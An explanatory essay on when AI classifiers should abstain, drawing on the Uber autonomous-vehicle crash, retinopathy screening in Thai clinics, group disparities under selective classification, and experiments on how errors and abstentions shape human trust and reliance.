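The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It needed those positions to tell which way a person was walking across a road, so after each new label it could only treat her as stationary or assume that she would follow the lane like traffic.

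The label "other" meant an unknown object, so the system was in effect abstaining. It then assumed that the object would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was already directly in the car's path. This fallback treated missing information about the class as evidence that the object would not move. The laser scanner had still measured the object's position, and the car should have prepared for a wider range of movements because the class was unknown. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers about 5.5 metres in 3.9 seconds, more than the width of a lane.

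A correct label might not have been enough either. The system did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It might have used her measured movement to predict that she would cross, but only if it had kept labelling her as a pedestrian. A vehicle needs to keep an object's position history even when the label changes, and to treat any solid object as a possible obstacle even when it has no label.

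The system had time to act. The car was travelling at about 45 mph and, ignoring any processing delay, could stop in roughly 42 metres within the system's braking limits. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and still about 48 metres away at 2.6 seconds. By the time the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid her within those limits.

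It then suppressed braking for one second without warning the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. It intended the delay to give the system time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was designed to use maximum braking only when that could still prevent a crash, so it did not brake hard to make this one less severe.

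The human fallback also failed. According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that the operator was not watching the road because of her phone. She had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. About 19 minutes before the crash, she had taken control 3 seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging, but the final alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but she would have had to notice the danger herself.

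The Volvo also had its own automatic braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked. Still, braking can help even if the car doesn't stop completely, because in the 17 cases slowing down gave her time to walk past.

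After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's braking system active. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. But the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so the simulation does not show how well it would handle an object it could not identify. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before.

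### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

In the crash, the fallback came too late or did not happen. Patients in a Thai eye-screening programme had a fallback, but many found it hard to use. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied Google software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes regular visits over eight months to clinics in two provinces.

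Before the software arrived, nurses sent the photographs to an eye specialist, usually off-site. Beede and colleagues report that results for normal-looking images typically took one to two weeks. Nurses sometimes sent suspicious images by instant message and got an answer within days or even hours. Most nurses could recognise a diseased eye but not judge how severe the disease was. The software was meant to give an answer while the patient was still in the clinic.

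The developers of Google's medical AI trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to refuse any image below a quality threshold. This rule is sensible because a blurred image can hide early damage. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (Heaven, 2020) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

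Patients whose images the system rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. That was a burden for anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image and thought the trip unnecessary. They sometimes lost time retaking or editing photographs. A second photograph taken in the same dim room was likely to have the same fault, so retaking it often didn't help.

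Slow internet connections had a similar effect, because the software ran on remote computers and patients could be left without a result, as they were after a rejection. One nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. and a clinic that could screen only ten people in the first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* notes that network problems sometimes led clinics to reschedule appointments.

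Rejections can overload the next step. Suppose a clinic screens 100 patients, ten of whom need a specialist, and the software rejects 20 patients' images regardless of whether they have the disease. If it makes no mistakes on the others, it refers eight sick patients. The specialists must also see the 20 rejected patients, two sick and 18 healthy, so they see 28 people instead of ten. If one of the two rejected sick patients cannot make the trip, that person's disease goes untreated, but the software's error rate is still zero because it never gave that patient an answer.

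Sending rejected cases onward is still safer than treating them as healthy. In *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, Heydon, Egan and colleagues evaluated software on images from the English screening programme. The software grouped technical failures with images that showed signs of disease. If human graders then examine that group's images, the extra burden is mostly graders' time rather than patients' travel. The Thai clinics could in principle have sent rejected images to the remote specialists they had used before, although some would have been too poor for a person to judge either. Better lighting would have reduced rejections, and Beede and colleagues recommended changes to the clinics' surroundings as well as to the system.

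### Unequal abstention

The people who choose the cut-off often don't bear the consequences of an abstention. A stricter cut-off improves the developer's error rate, but a nurse loses time and a patient loses a day's wages. In Chow's terms, the developer may set A too low because other people bear most of it. Measuring A in the field means counting repeat photographs, journeys and missed appointments as well as the specialists' hours.

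The cost can also fall mainly on one group of people. Jones and colleagues showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021) that abstaining can raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups, and that it can even make the answers for some groups less accurate. An invented example shows how:

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
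| Errors if the system answers everything | 90 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 130 (13%) |
| Cases answered with a cut-off | 700 | 50 | 750 |
| Errors among those answers | 20 (2.9%) | 25 (50%) | 45 (6%) |

The overall error rate falls from 13% to 6%, but in group B it rises from 40% to 50%, because the system was more confident in many of its wrong labels for that group than in its correct ones. This can happen when a classifier relies on a clue that is misleading for one group. For example, a program that recognises waterbirds partly by the water behind them may confidently mislabel ducks on dry land. The few it labels correctly are then among its least confident answers, so a confidence cut-off removes them first.

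In such cases, a stricter cut-off for group B makes its results worse. Abstaining on the whole group would avoid the errors but deny everyone in it the benefit of the system. Jones and colleagues instead trained classifiers to reach similar accuracy in every group before adding abstention, which then improved accuracy for each group. Developers who use this remedy must know which groups matter and have enough examples from each, which may be difficult when the groups depend on sensitive information such as ethnicity. Measuring each group separately, as Rabanser and Papernot recommend, would at least expose the problem, which cannot be seen from the overall figure of 6%.

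Unequal abstention means that groups are treated differently, even if the system's answers are equally accurate for everyone. In the example, the system abstains on 22% of group A and 50% of group B. If a lender used it to decide clear applications at once and sent the rest to manual review, applicants from group B would have to wait more than twice as often. They might also face more questions or a reviewer with different standards. The lender described earlier did this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident if the training data contain few examples from one group.

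*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines this problem in consumer credit and content moderation, and argues that a seemingly neutral cut-off on uncertainty can lead to unlawful discrimination under UK law. It compares abstention with what it calls selective friction, in which the human decision-maker still sees the uncertain prediction, but with a prominent warning meant to slow the decision down. The paper considers friction more promising because it keeps the uncertainty visible and encourages more careful judgement, though it also carries legal risks. But a lender who sees the doubtful prediction may simply follow it despite the warning.

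## How obvious mistakes affect trust

When a classifier abstains, users can lose time, have to make extra journeys and miss labels that would have been correct. One argument for accepting these drawbacks is that abstaining protects trust. This is true only if people who see a system err trust it less than people who don't, and if obvious mistakes, which users can recognise without special effort, reduce trust more than the same number of mistakes that are hard to spot.

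Researchers measure the damage to trust by asking users to rate their trust, or by recording how often users rely on the system's answers or whether they stake a reward on them. They also ask users how often they think the system was right, which is its perceived accuracy. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) treats perceived accuracy as an indirect measure of trust, and notes that other researchers count how often users agree with wrong outputs.

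Trust and reliance can change separately. Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. One reason is that users also weigh their own ability. Ross (2008) cites in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* a 1994 experiment by Lee and Moray in which operators tended to use automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. Suppose an operator rates her trust in an aid at 80 out of 100 and her own ability at 60. A mistake that lowers her trust to 70 won't stop her from using the aid, but it would if she rated her own ability at 75.

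### Seeing a system make mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments with students at Cameron University. Participants judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. That information increased both trust and reliance.

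People may also refuse to rely on a machine that they know is better than they are. Ross describes an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2001) in which students and a machine each judged 200 slides. The researchers told the students how well both had done, then asked them whether their extra course credit should depend on ten random trials from their own record or from the machine's. Of the 36 students whose machine had done better, 31 chose their own record. Those whose machine had done worse sensibly chose their own record too.

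Ross points out that the students may have wanted to stay in control or felt that they ought to earn the credit themselves, so visible mistakes may not explain their behavior. To rule out these other explanations, researchers need a comparison group that never saw the machine make a mistake.

In experiments on what they called algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts and see its errors, while others did not. Everyone then chose whether to tie a payment to the algorithm's future forecasts or to a human's. Participants who had seen the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even if they had seen it beat the human. This is good evidence that seeing mistakes reduces reliance. But the mistakes were ordinary forecasting errors, so the experiments don't show whether absurd ones reduce reliance more.

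The soldier task also makes the aid look worse than it is. In the version Ross describes, participants gave their own answer before they saw the aid's. A participant who had spotted a soldier knew the aid had missed him if it reported nothing. But if she had seen nothing and the aid reported a soldier, she couldn't tell whether she had missed him or the aid had raised a false alarm.

Suppose 100 slides show a soldier, and the participant and the aid each miss 20 of them, independently of each other. She spots 80 soldiers and sees the aid miss 16 of those. The aid finds 16 of the 20 she misses, but to her those look like possible false alarms. She can therefore be certain of 16 misses by the aid and none of her own, even though the two are equally good at finding soldiers.

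### Easy mistakes and hard ones

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had participants look for targets with an automated aid to test whether it matters which mistakes the aid makes. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either the easy trials or the difficult ones. In the second, it made mistakes on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult ones, and the mistakes were either misses or false alarms.

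In both experiments, participants whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less than participants whose aid failed only on difficult ones. They also relied on it less, disagreeing with it more often on difficult trials. In the first experiment, they were rejecting advice on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, even though their aid did not miss targets on those trials.

Their own detection got worse as a result. Madhavan and colleagues describe a lower decision criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting a target. Suppose the evidence averages 0 without a target and 1.5 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and half of the trials contain a target. A person using the best criterion, 0.75, catches 77% of targets and gives a false alarm on 23% of the other trials, so 77% of answers are correct. With a criterion of 0.25, the person catches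 89% of targets but gives false alarms on 40% of the other trials, and accuracy falls to about 75%.

Misses and false alarms by the aid had similar effects. If people had only been compensating for the aid's errors, they would have reported more targets when it missed them and fewer when it gave false alarms. The similar effects therefore fit a general loss of trust better than a correction for one kind of error.

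Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, measured perceived accuracy. They used sentences in which people described a laptop or a jacket they wanted to buy, so the correct label was known. To grade the sentences by difficulty, they asked 54 people to guess the product, with at least ten guesses per sentence. Everyone guessed correctly on the easy sentences, such as one asking for "lots of pockets and a hood", and about 70–80% did on the difficult ones. Guesses split roughly evenly on the "impossible" sentences, such as a plan to "buy a new cheap one".

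The researchers then divided 225 other people into five groups of 45. Each person saw 30 sentences with labels and marked each label as correct or not, without being told the true answer. Four groups saw ten sentences of each difficulty, and the fifth saw only easy ones. For each of three groups, the researchers inserted eight wrong labels, all on sentences of the same difficulty, so each imaginary classifier was 73% accurate. At the end, participants estimated how many labels had been right.

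| Wrong labels | True accuracy | Perceived accuracy | Labels that participants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, on easy sentences | 73% | 66% | 64% |
| 8, on difficult sentences | 73% | 73% | 79% |
| 8, on impossible sentences | 73% | 78% | 86% |
| None, mixed sentences | 100% | 82% | 89% |
| None, easy sentences only | 100% | 95% | 99% |

The three classifiers that each made eight mistakes differed significantly in perceived accuracy. On the same mixed sentences, a perfect classifier had a perceived accuracy of 82%. Removing eight mistakes on easy sentences would therefore raise perceived accuracy by about 16 percentage points, compared with about four for removing eight on impossible sentences. A developer who cares about reputation has a strong incentive to remove mistakes on easy sentences first.

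Participants also rated the classifiers from 1 to 7. The one that failed on easy sentences scored 5.29, while those that failed on difficult and impossible sentences scored 5.49 and 5.87. The difference between easy and difficult was not significant. Even the classifier with eight obvious mistakes in 30 labels scored well above the middle of the scale, perhaps because nothing depended on the labels.

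*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a similar result by Raux and Dreyfuss, who found that people give lower estimates of accuracy after an error on an "easy" task than after one on a "hard" task.

### Absurd mistakes and severe ones

Some mistakes are obvious but not absurd, such as labelling a photograph of a cat "dog". In *More Than Accuracy*, Heuer and Breiter (2020) asked whether people care about the difference between these mistakes and absurd ones. They trained three networks, with accuracies of 51%, 65% and 83%, to sort small photographs into ten classes. Students who had taken a course in machine learning or data science, and engineers who worked in the field, reviewed predictions from each network and classified the images themselves. The researchers then interviewed ten of the students and five of the engineers.

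Several interviewees thought better of a wrong label if a person could plausibly have made the same mistake. One said that calling a cat a dog was better than calling it an airplane. An engineer said of the first error he found in a system, "it destroyed my trust." These remarks support the idea that the absurdity of a mistake affects trust, but they come from a handful of people who knew how such networks work. The interviews also didn't compare trust after absurd mistakes with trust after plausible ones, so they can't show how large the difference is or whether it would change anyone's behaviour.

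A mistake's severity is different from its implausibility, since an absurd label may be harmless and a plausible one dangerous. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on severity with 364 people recruited online. Participants played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each saw a simulated classifier label 14 images, with either no mistakes or one false alarm, in which it flagged something harmless as dangerous. In a separate survey, 117 people had rated which false alarms were severe. The false alarm came first, last or at a random point, and participants rated their trust at the end on a scale from 1 to 5.

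Average trust was 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. Trust was lowest, averaging 2.72, after a severe mistake on the last image. It averaged 3.35 when the mistake on the last image was mild. One participant wrote that the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

### Why an obvious mistake may count for more

One explanation is that users draw conclusions about the whole system from a single mistake. Suppose a sound classifier errs on 1% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, while a faulty classifier errs on 10% and 30%. A user who thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is faulty sees it make one mistake. If the item was hard, a faulty system is 1.5 times as likely as a sound one to make that mistake, and the chance that the system is faulty rises to about 14%. If the item was easy, a faulty system is ten times as likely to make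 the mistake, and the chance rises to about 53%.

This inference is reasonable if the things that people find easy are also easy for the classifier, but often they aren't. The waterbird program described earlier may misclassify a duck on dry land, which people recognise easily, and still correctly classify a blurred duck on a lake. A user who saw the mistake would be wrong to reject the correct answer because of it.

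The inference can also extend to other parts of a system. Ross cites an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) on a simulated industrial process. Distrust of one automated component spread to components related to it in structure, function or cause, but not to the whole system. In Ross's own search-and-rescue simulation, participants used two aids at once, and the reliability of one affected how much they trusted and relied on the other.

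Mistakes may also reduce trust because people expect machines to be perfect. Ross compares this to a calculator, which people assume either works or is broken. Participants in a soldier-detection experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues expected a machine partner to be more accurate than a human one before they had used it. After practice, they expected both to be equally accurate. If this explanation is right, the same mistake should reduce trust in a machine more than trust in a person.

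The evidence on that prediction conflicts. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Ross found the opposite in the search-and-rescue simulation, where participants were less likely to agree with a supposed human teammate than with a robot after the same obvious mistake. People may attribute a forecasting error to a flaw in the formula and a person's failure to notice something obvious to carelessness, but neither experiment tests this explanation.

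Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may also weigh more when people estimate how often a classifier is wrong, because they are easier to recall. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic.

The study's own figures suggest that participants simply noticed more of the obvious mistakes. The group with easy mistakes rejected 36% of the labels and later estimated that 34% had been wrong, so there is no sign that they exaggerated striking mistakes in memory. When the mistakes fell on impossible sentences, participants rejected only 14% of the labels. They accepted 67% of the labels on those sentences, even though the classifier got only 20% right, and several explained that they had given it the benefit of the doubt. Papenmeier and colleagues also never told participants whether a person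 or a machine had produced the labels, so an expectation that machines are perfect is an unlikely cause.

The effect in the target-detection experiments may also arise partly because people notice more of an aid's mistakes on easy trials. A person who misses a hard target can't see that the aid missed it as well, so an aid that failed on easy trials may have appeared to fail more often than one that failed on hard trials.

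To separate noticing from inference, researchers have to make every mistake visible, however hard the question. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) comes close, because its participants could work out after every answer whether the aid had been right. When participants ended up with a wrong answer after wrong advice, they lost 5.0 points of trust if their own first answer had been right and 4.2 points if it had been wrong. The inference explanation predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Participants who abandoned a correct answer probably weren't sure of it, so these questions were hardly easy for them, and a cleaner experiment might find a larger effect.

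### How trust moves from one answer to the next

Yang and colleagues showed 75 people 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 trials, participants then saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An automated aid recommended one of the two, and participants gave a final answer and saw whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

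| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after wrong advice and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after right advice. Averaging the rows gives a loss of 4.3 and a gain of 1.6, so one piece of wrong advice offsets nearly three pieces of right advice, and trust should hold steady when the aid is right about 73% of the time. The final ratings roughly fit this estimate. After 40 trials, average trust was 56.6 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 73.8 at 80% and 81.6 at 90%.

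This asymmetry is largely reasonable, because anyone who expects a system to be right most of the time learns more from its mistakes than from its successes. Suppose a careful user thinks that an aid is either 90% or 70% reliable. Right advice is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, times as likely from the better aid, while wrong advice is 0.3/0.1, or 3, times as likely from the worse one. She would need between four and five successes to cancel the evidence of one failure.

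The table also shows that participants lost the least trust after wrong advice they had rejected, and significantly more when the aid's advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that people partly forgive a mistake if it does no harm. This complicates the trust argument, because users nearly always reject an absurd label. Such a label may therefore reduce trust less than a believable one that they accept and later discover is wrong.

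Earlier experiments with fewer failures found the same asymmetry. Lee and Moray (1992), as described by Yang and colleagues, had operators control two pumps and a heater in a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked and fell sharply when it failed, which happened in trials 26 and 40 of the 50 main trials. According to Ross, larger faults produced larger drops in trust. Operators also relied on the automation less, even though their performance hardly changed. Manzey and colleagues (2012) found that trust fell sharply after one or two failures among about twenty successes.

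A mistake can damage trust more when the system states it confidently. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) had people bet on whether a question-answering system was correct after seeing how confident it was. The bets allowed the researchers to measure reliance as well as attitude. A few confidently wrong answers damaged trust, and it didn't recover easily. Participants were more forgiving when the system was right but had expressed little confidence, although this affected their possible winnings just as much. These results suggest that developers can protect trust by lowering inflated confidence scores, even if the labels stay the same.

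### Trust that survives a failure

A classifier can easily regain a few lost points of trust if it then gives many correct answers. In the social media version of Freel and colleagues' experiment, some people who saw the classifier fail on the first image changed their minds over the next 13. One wrote that it "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool."

When the researchers compared individual groups, the only significant losses of trust followed a severe mistake on the last image in the military setting. Trust was then 0.85 points lower than in the military group that saw no mistake. Participants rated their trust right after that image, so trust had no time to recover. None of the differences in the social media setting was significant.

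That doesn't show that trust was unharmed, because the 364 participants were split into 16 groups of only about 23 and the researchers used a strict correction for multiple comparisons. In the social media setting, trust was 0.55 points lower after a severe mistake on the last image than after no mistake. This is about two-thirds of the drop in the military setting, but the groups were too small to distinguish it from chance. The experiment gives stronger evidence that severity and timing matter than that most mistakes don't affect trust.

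In stronger examples, people kept relying on automation after failures. Freel and colleagues cite work by Parasuraman and colleagues in which participants still relied on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. Ross describes an experiment by Gempler and Wickens (1998) in which highly reliable air traffic displays failed several times. Overall performance dropped dramatically, but participants continued to rely on the displays and reported no change in trust. The errors may have done so little damage to trust because a wrong prediction on a traffic display, unlike a soldier in plain view, is hard to recognise at the time.

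Students in the soldier task still sometimes followed the aid's advice. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students judged 226 slides, with or without an aid that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Students with an aid answered wrongly on 27% of the trials where it was wrong and 13% of those where it was right. The aid's mistakes misled some students, whatever its overall reliability. So in the same kind of task, some students can refuse to stake their credit on a better machine while others accept a machine's wrong answers. A student judging a single slide has only a glimpse of the picture and the aid's answer to go on. The aid's failures may carry more weight when students choose whether their own record or the machine's will count, because they are then judging the machine as a whole.

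### What an explanation can repair

In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, knowing why an aid might err helped preserve participants' trust in it. The explanation may have limited what they concluded from a mistake. In a hypothetical case, people who know that a detector looks for human shapes and can mistake a shadow for a person would learn little from a false alarm in a wood about how it performs in an open field.

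This result also helps to separate the proposed mechanisms. Giving users a reason for an error doesn't make the error harder to notice or remember, so noticing and memory alone can't easily account for the effect. The reason does change what users infer from the error and gives them grounds not to expect perfection, so the result fits both the inference and the expectation explanations.

Madhavan and colleagues similarly recommended telling operators specifically what an aid can't do. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) cite studies in which explanations written by hand helped maintain trust in systems that weren't fully reliable, and they developed a way for robots to generate such explanations automatically. For a classifier, a useful explanation might be that it often confuses motorcycles with bicycles at night. But a particular mistake by a deep network can rarely be explained so clearly,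 and a merely plausible explanation could restore trust that isn't justified. Dzindolet and colleagues found that knowing why the aid might err increased trust even when the increase was unwarranted.

*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reviews evidence that users find it hard to trust a system that performs badly, even when it gives explanations designed to build trust, and that lost trust can be slow to return. It also cites a finding that errors by an automated vehicle reduce trust more than problems caused by other drivers or the road. An explanation that blames outside conditions might therefore reduce the loss of trust, but only if users believe it.

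Giving people some control is another option. In a 2018 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An operator who can correct a wrong label may tolerate it better than one who can only accept it or switch the system off.

Whether to repair trust depends on whether the trust was justified. Peters and Scharlau argue that because AI models make mistakes, researchers should study how people come to distrust a particular answer as closely as they study how to build trust. By their reasoning, a user who starts checking labels after a classifier labels a cat an airplane may be right to do so.

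### From students to trained operators

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, who spent less than an hour with an unfamiliar system and had little to lose. A reactor operator may use the same diagnostic aid for years and so already have a good estimate of its reliability. One absurd label among thousands of correct ones therefore affects the operator's trust less than one in 14 would.

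Experience can also change how people respond to the same fault. Ross describes an experiment by Riley (1994) in which nearly all the students switched off faulty automation, but almost half of the pilots kept using it. Ross suggests that the pilots continued out of habit, because they use automation more at work. If that is right, experiments on students overstate how readily professionals abandon a system after a visible failure.

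Expertise can also reduce trust. A specialist recognises more mistakes than a novice, so wrong labels that seem plausible to a student may be obvious to her. She is also more confident in her own judgement, and Ross cites evidence that experts in a task tend to hold more negative opinions of automation for it. When her trust in the aid falls, it may soon drop below her confidence in herself. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

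Experts are hard to recruit in large numbers. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a simulation in which experienced pilots monitored groups of four drones, some of which made errors. The simulation had 13 participants, compared with 225 in the experiment on laptops and jackets. With so few people, researchers can detect only large effects and would probably miss a difference in trust as small as those between some of the student groups.

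Workplace rules also weaken the link between trust and reliance. A nurse whose clinic requires a software check before every referral has to keep using the software, so a loss of trust may appear only in how she treats its answers. She might double-check more of them, or carry out a referral she privately thinks is wrong.

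## How people respond when the system abstains

Both the safety argument and the trust argument depend on how people respond to an abstention. Several experiments have compared a system that abstains with one that always answers. Most of the wrong answers were hard to recognise, so these experiments test the safety argument better than the trust argument.

### Wrong labels, right labels and no labels

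Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, reused the sentences about laptops and jackets from the earlier experiment on easy and hard mistakes. They asked 30 people to label the sentences, with "don't know" as an option, then picked 20 that everyone labelled correctly and the ten that got the most "don't know" answers. One of the ten was a request for quality "no matter what brand", and 63% of people couldn't say which product it described.

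Another 108 people labelled all 30 sentences with help from imaginary software. It always labelled the clear sentences correctly. On the ambiguous ones, it suggested the right product, the wrong product or nothing, depending on the participant's group. Participants then rated the software on scales from 1 to 7.

| Software's output on ambiguous sentences | Users' accuracy on them | Rated performance | Rated competence | Rated trustworthiness |
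|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestion | 76% | 6.00 | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| No suggestion | 69% | 5.89 | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong suggestion | 42% | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Compared with no suggestion, a wrong one cost users 27 percentage points of accuracy. A correct one gained them only seven, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.078). These figures give a rough estimate of how good a doubtful suggestion has to be before it is worth showing. If the software is right on a share a of the ambiguous sentences, users' expected accuracy in per cent is

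76a + 42(1 − a)

This exceeds 69 only when a is above 79%. Software that guessed between the two products would be right half the time and leave users at 59%, ten points lower than if it had abstained. The estimate assumes that people respond to a mixture of right and wrong suggestions as they did when every suggestion was right or every suggestion was wrong.

Many participants didn't notice the influence. In the group given wrong suggestions, 56% said the software had not affected their labels, compared with 47% of the group given correct ones. People can't easily correct for an influence they don't notice, which is a reason to withhold a doubtful label instead of relying on users to treat it with care.

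Wrong answers from an AI can also make people less willing to say "I don't know" themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to the AI hardly ever declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made them decline more often, but still far less than those without the AI.

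When the fallback is a person, it matters whether they keep their own doubts, because an operator who admits to being unsure may repeat a measurement or ask a colleague. Marcoccia and colleagues compared wrong AI advice with no AI at all, so we can't tell from their results whether people keep their doubts when an AI abstains.

### Why "the AI abstained" differs from no AI

Developers often evaluate abstention by simulation. They collect people's unaided decisions on a set of cases and use those decisions wherever the system would have abstained. This assumes that knowing a system has abstained doesn't change how people decide. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states.

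The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each has its own standard treatment. A patient can have any combination of these causes, or none. An AI scored each cause from 0 to 100. Every clinician judged three patients without the AI and then six with it. The AI showed 125 clinicians all its scores. For the other 134, it withheld potentially harmful scores and displayed "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

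The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, which no real system can do. Only about a tenth of the withheld scores were correct, compared with 91% of the rest. The experiment therefore measures how clinicians respond to abstentions that nearly always replace a wrong answer. The table covers only decisions where the AI's score was potentially harmful.

| | Clinician alone | AI's score shown | AI's score withheld |
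|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated, of those who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left untreated, of those who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The drop from 62% to 50% is an example of automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong answer when one would have decided correctly alone. Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level but did not help with missed treatment. Of 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians alone would miss 31, and clinicians who saw a deferral would miss 42. Jabbour and colleagues warn that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

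Abstaining still looks better than showing the wrong score. It led clinicians to treat 14 fewer of every 100 patients who didn't need treatment. They missed one more of every 100 who did, a difference well within chance. But the evidence for the improvement in accuracy is weak. The main statistical tests compare each AI group with clinicians working alone, not with the other AI group, so the rise from 50% to 55% may be due to chance. The remaining gap between 55% and 62% may also be due to chance. Clinicians also judged the unaided cases first, so fatigue could have contributed to the later errors.

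Clinicians may have missed treatments because they took a deferral to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. In a borderline case, a slight misreading would be enough to change the decision. Suppose a clinician puts the chance of heart failure at 55% and treats anything above 50%. If she assumes that a deferral is 0.7 times as likely when the patient has heart failure as when he doesn't, the odds fall from 1.22 to 0.86 and the chance falls to 46%, so she doesn't treat him.

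Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the displayed scores drew attention away from the diagnosis whose score was missing. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking for heart failure.

Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the problem. When the AI deferred, the rate of missed treatment rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. However, the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to formally compare such groups.

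Knowing that an AI had abstained helped people in another setting. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to look for animals, often distant or camouflaged, in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. An AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, but participants saw a notice saying so on only some of them. They were right on 58.4% of the photographs with no message and 61.9% of those with only this notice, although it didn't indicate whether an animal was there.

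Bondi and colleagues think participants concentrated harder on photographs they believed were difficult, but they didn't measure how long people looked. The benefit may also depend on seeing both marked and unmarked photographs, since participants could put less effort into the unmarked ones and more into the marked ones. A reviewer who receives only deferred photographs can't shift effort in this way.

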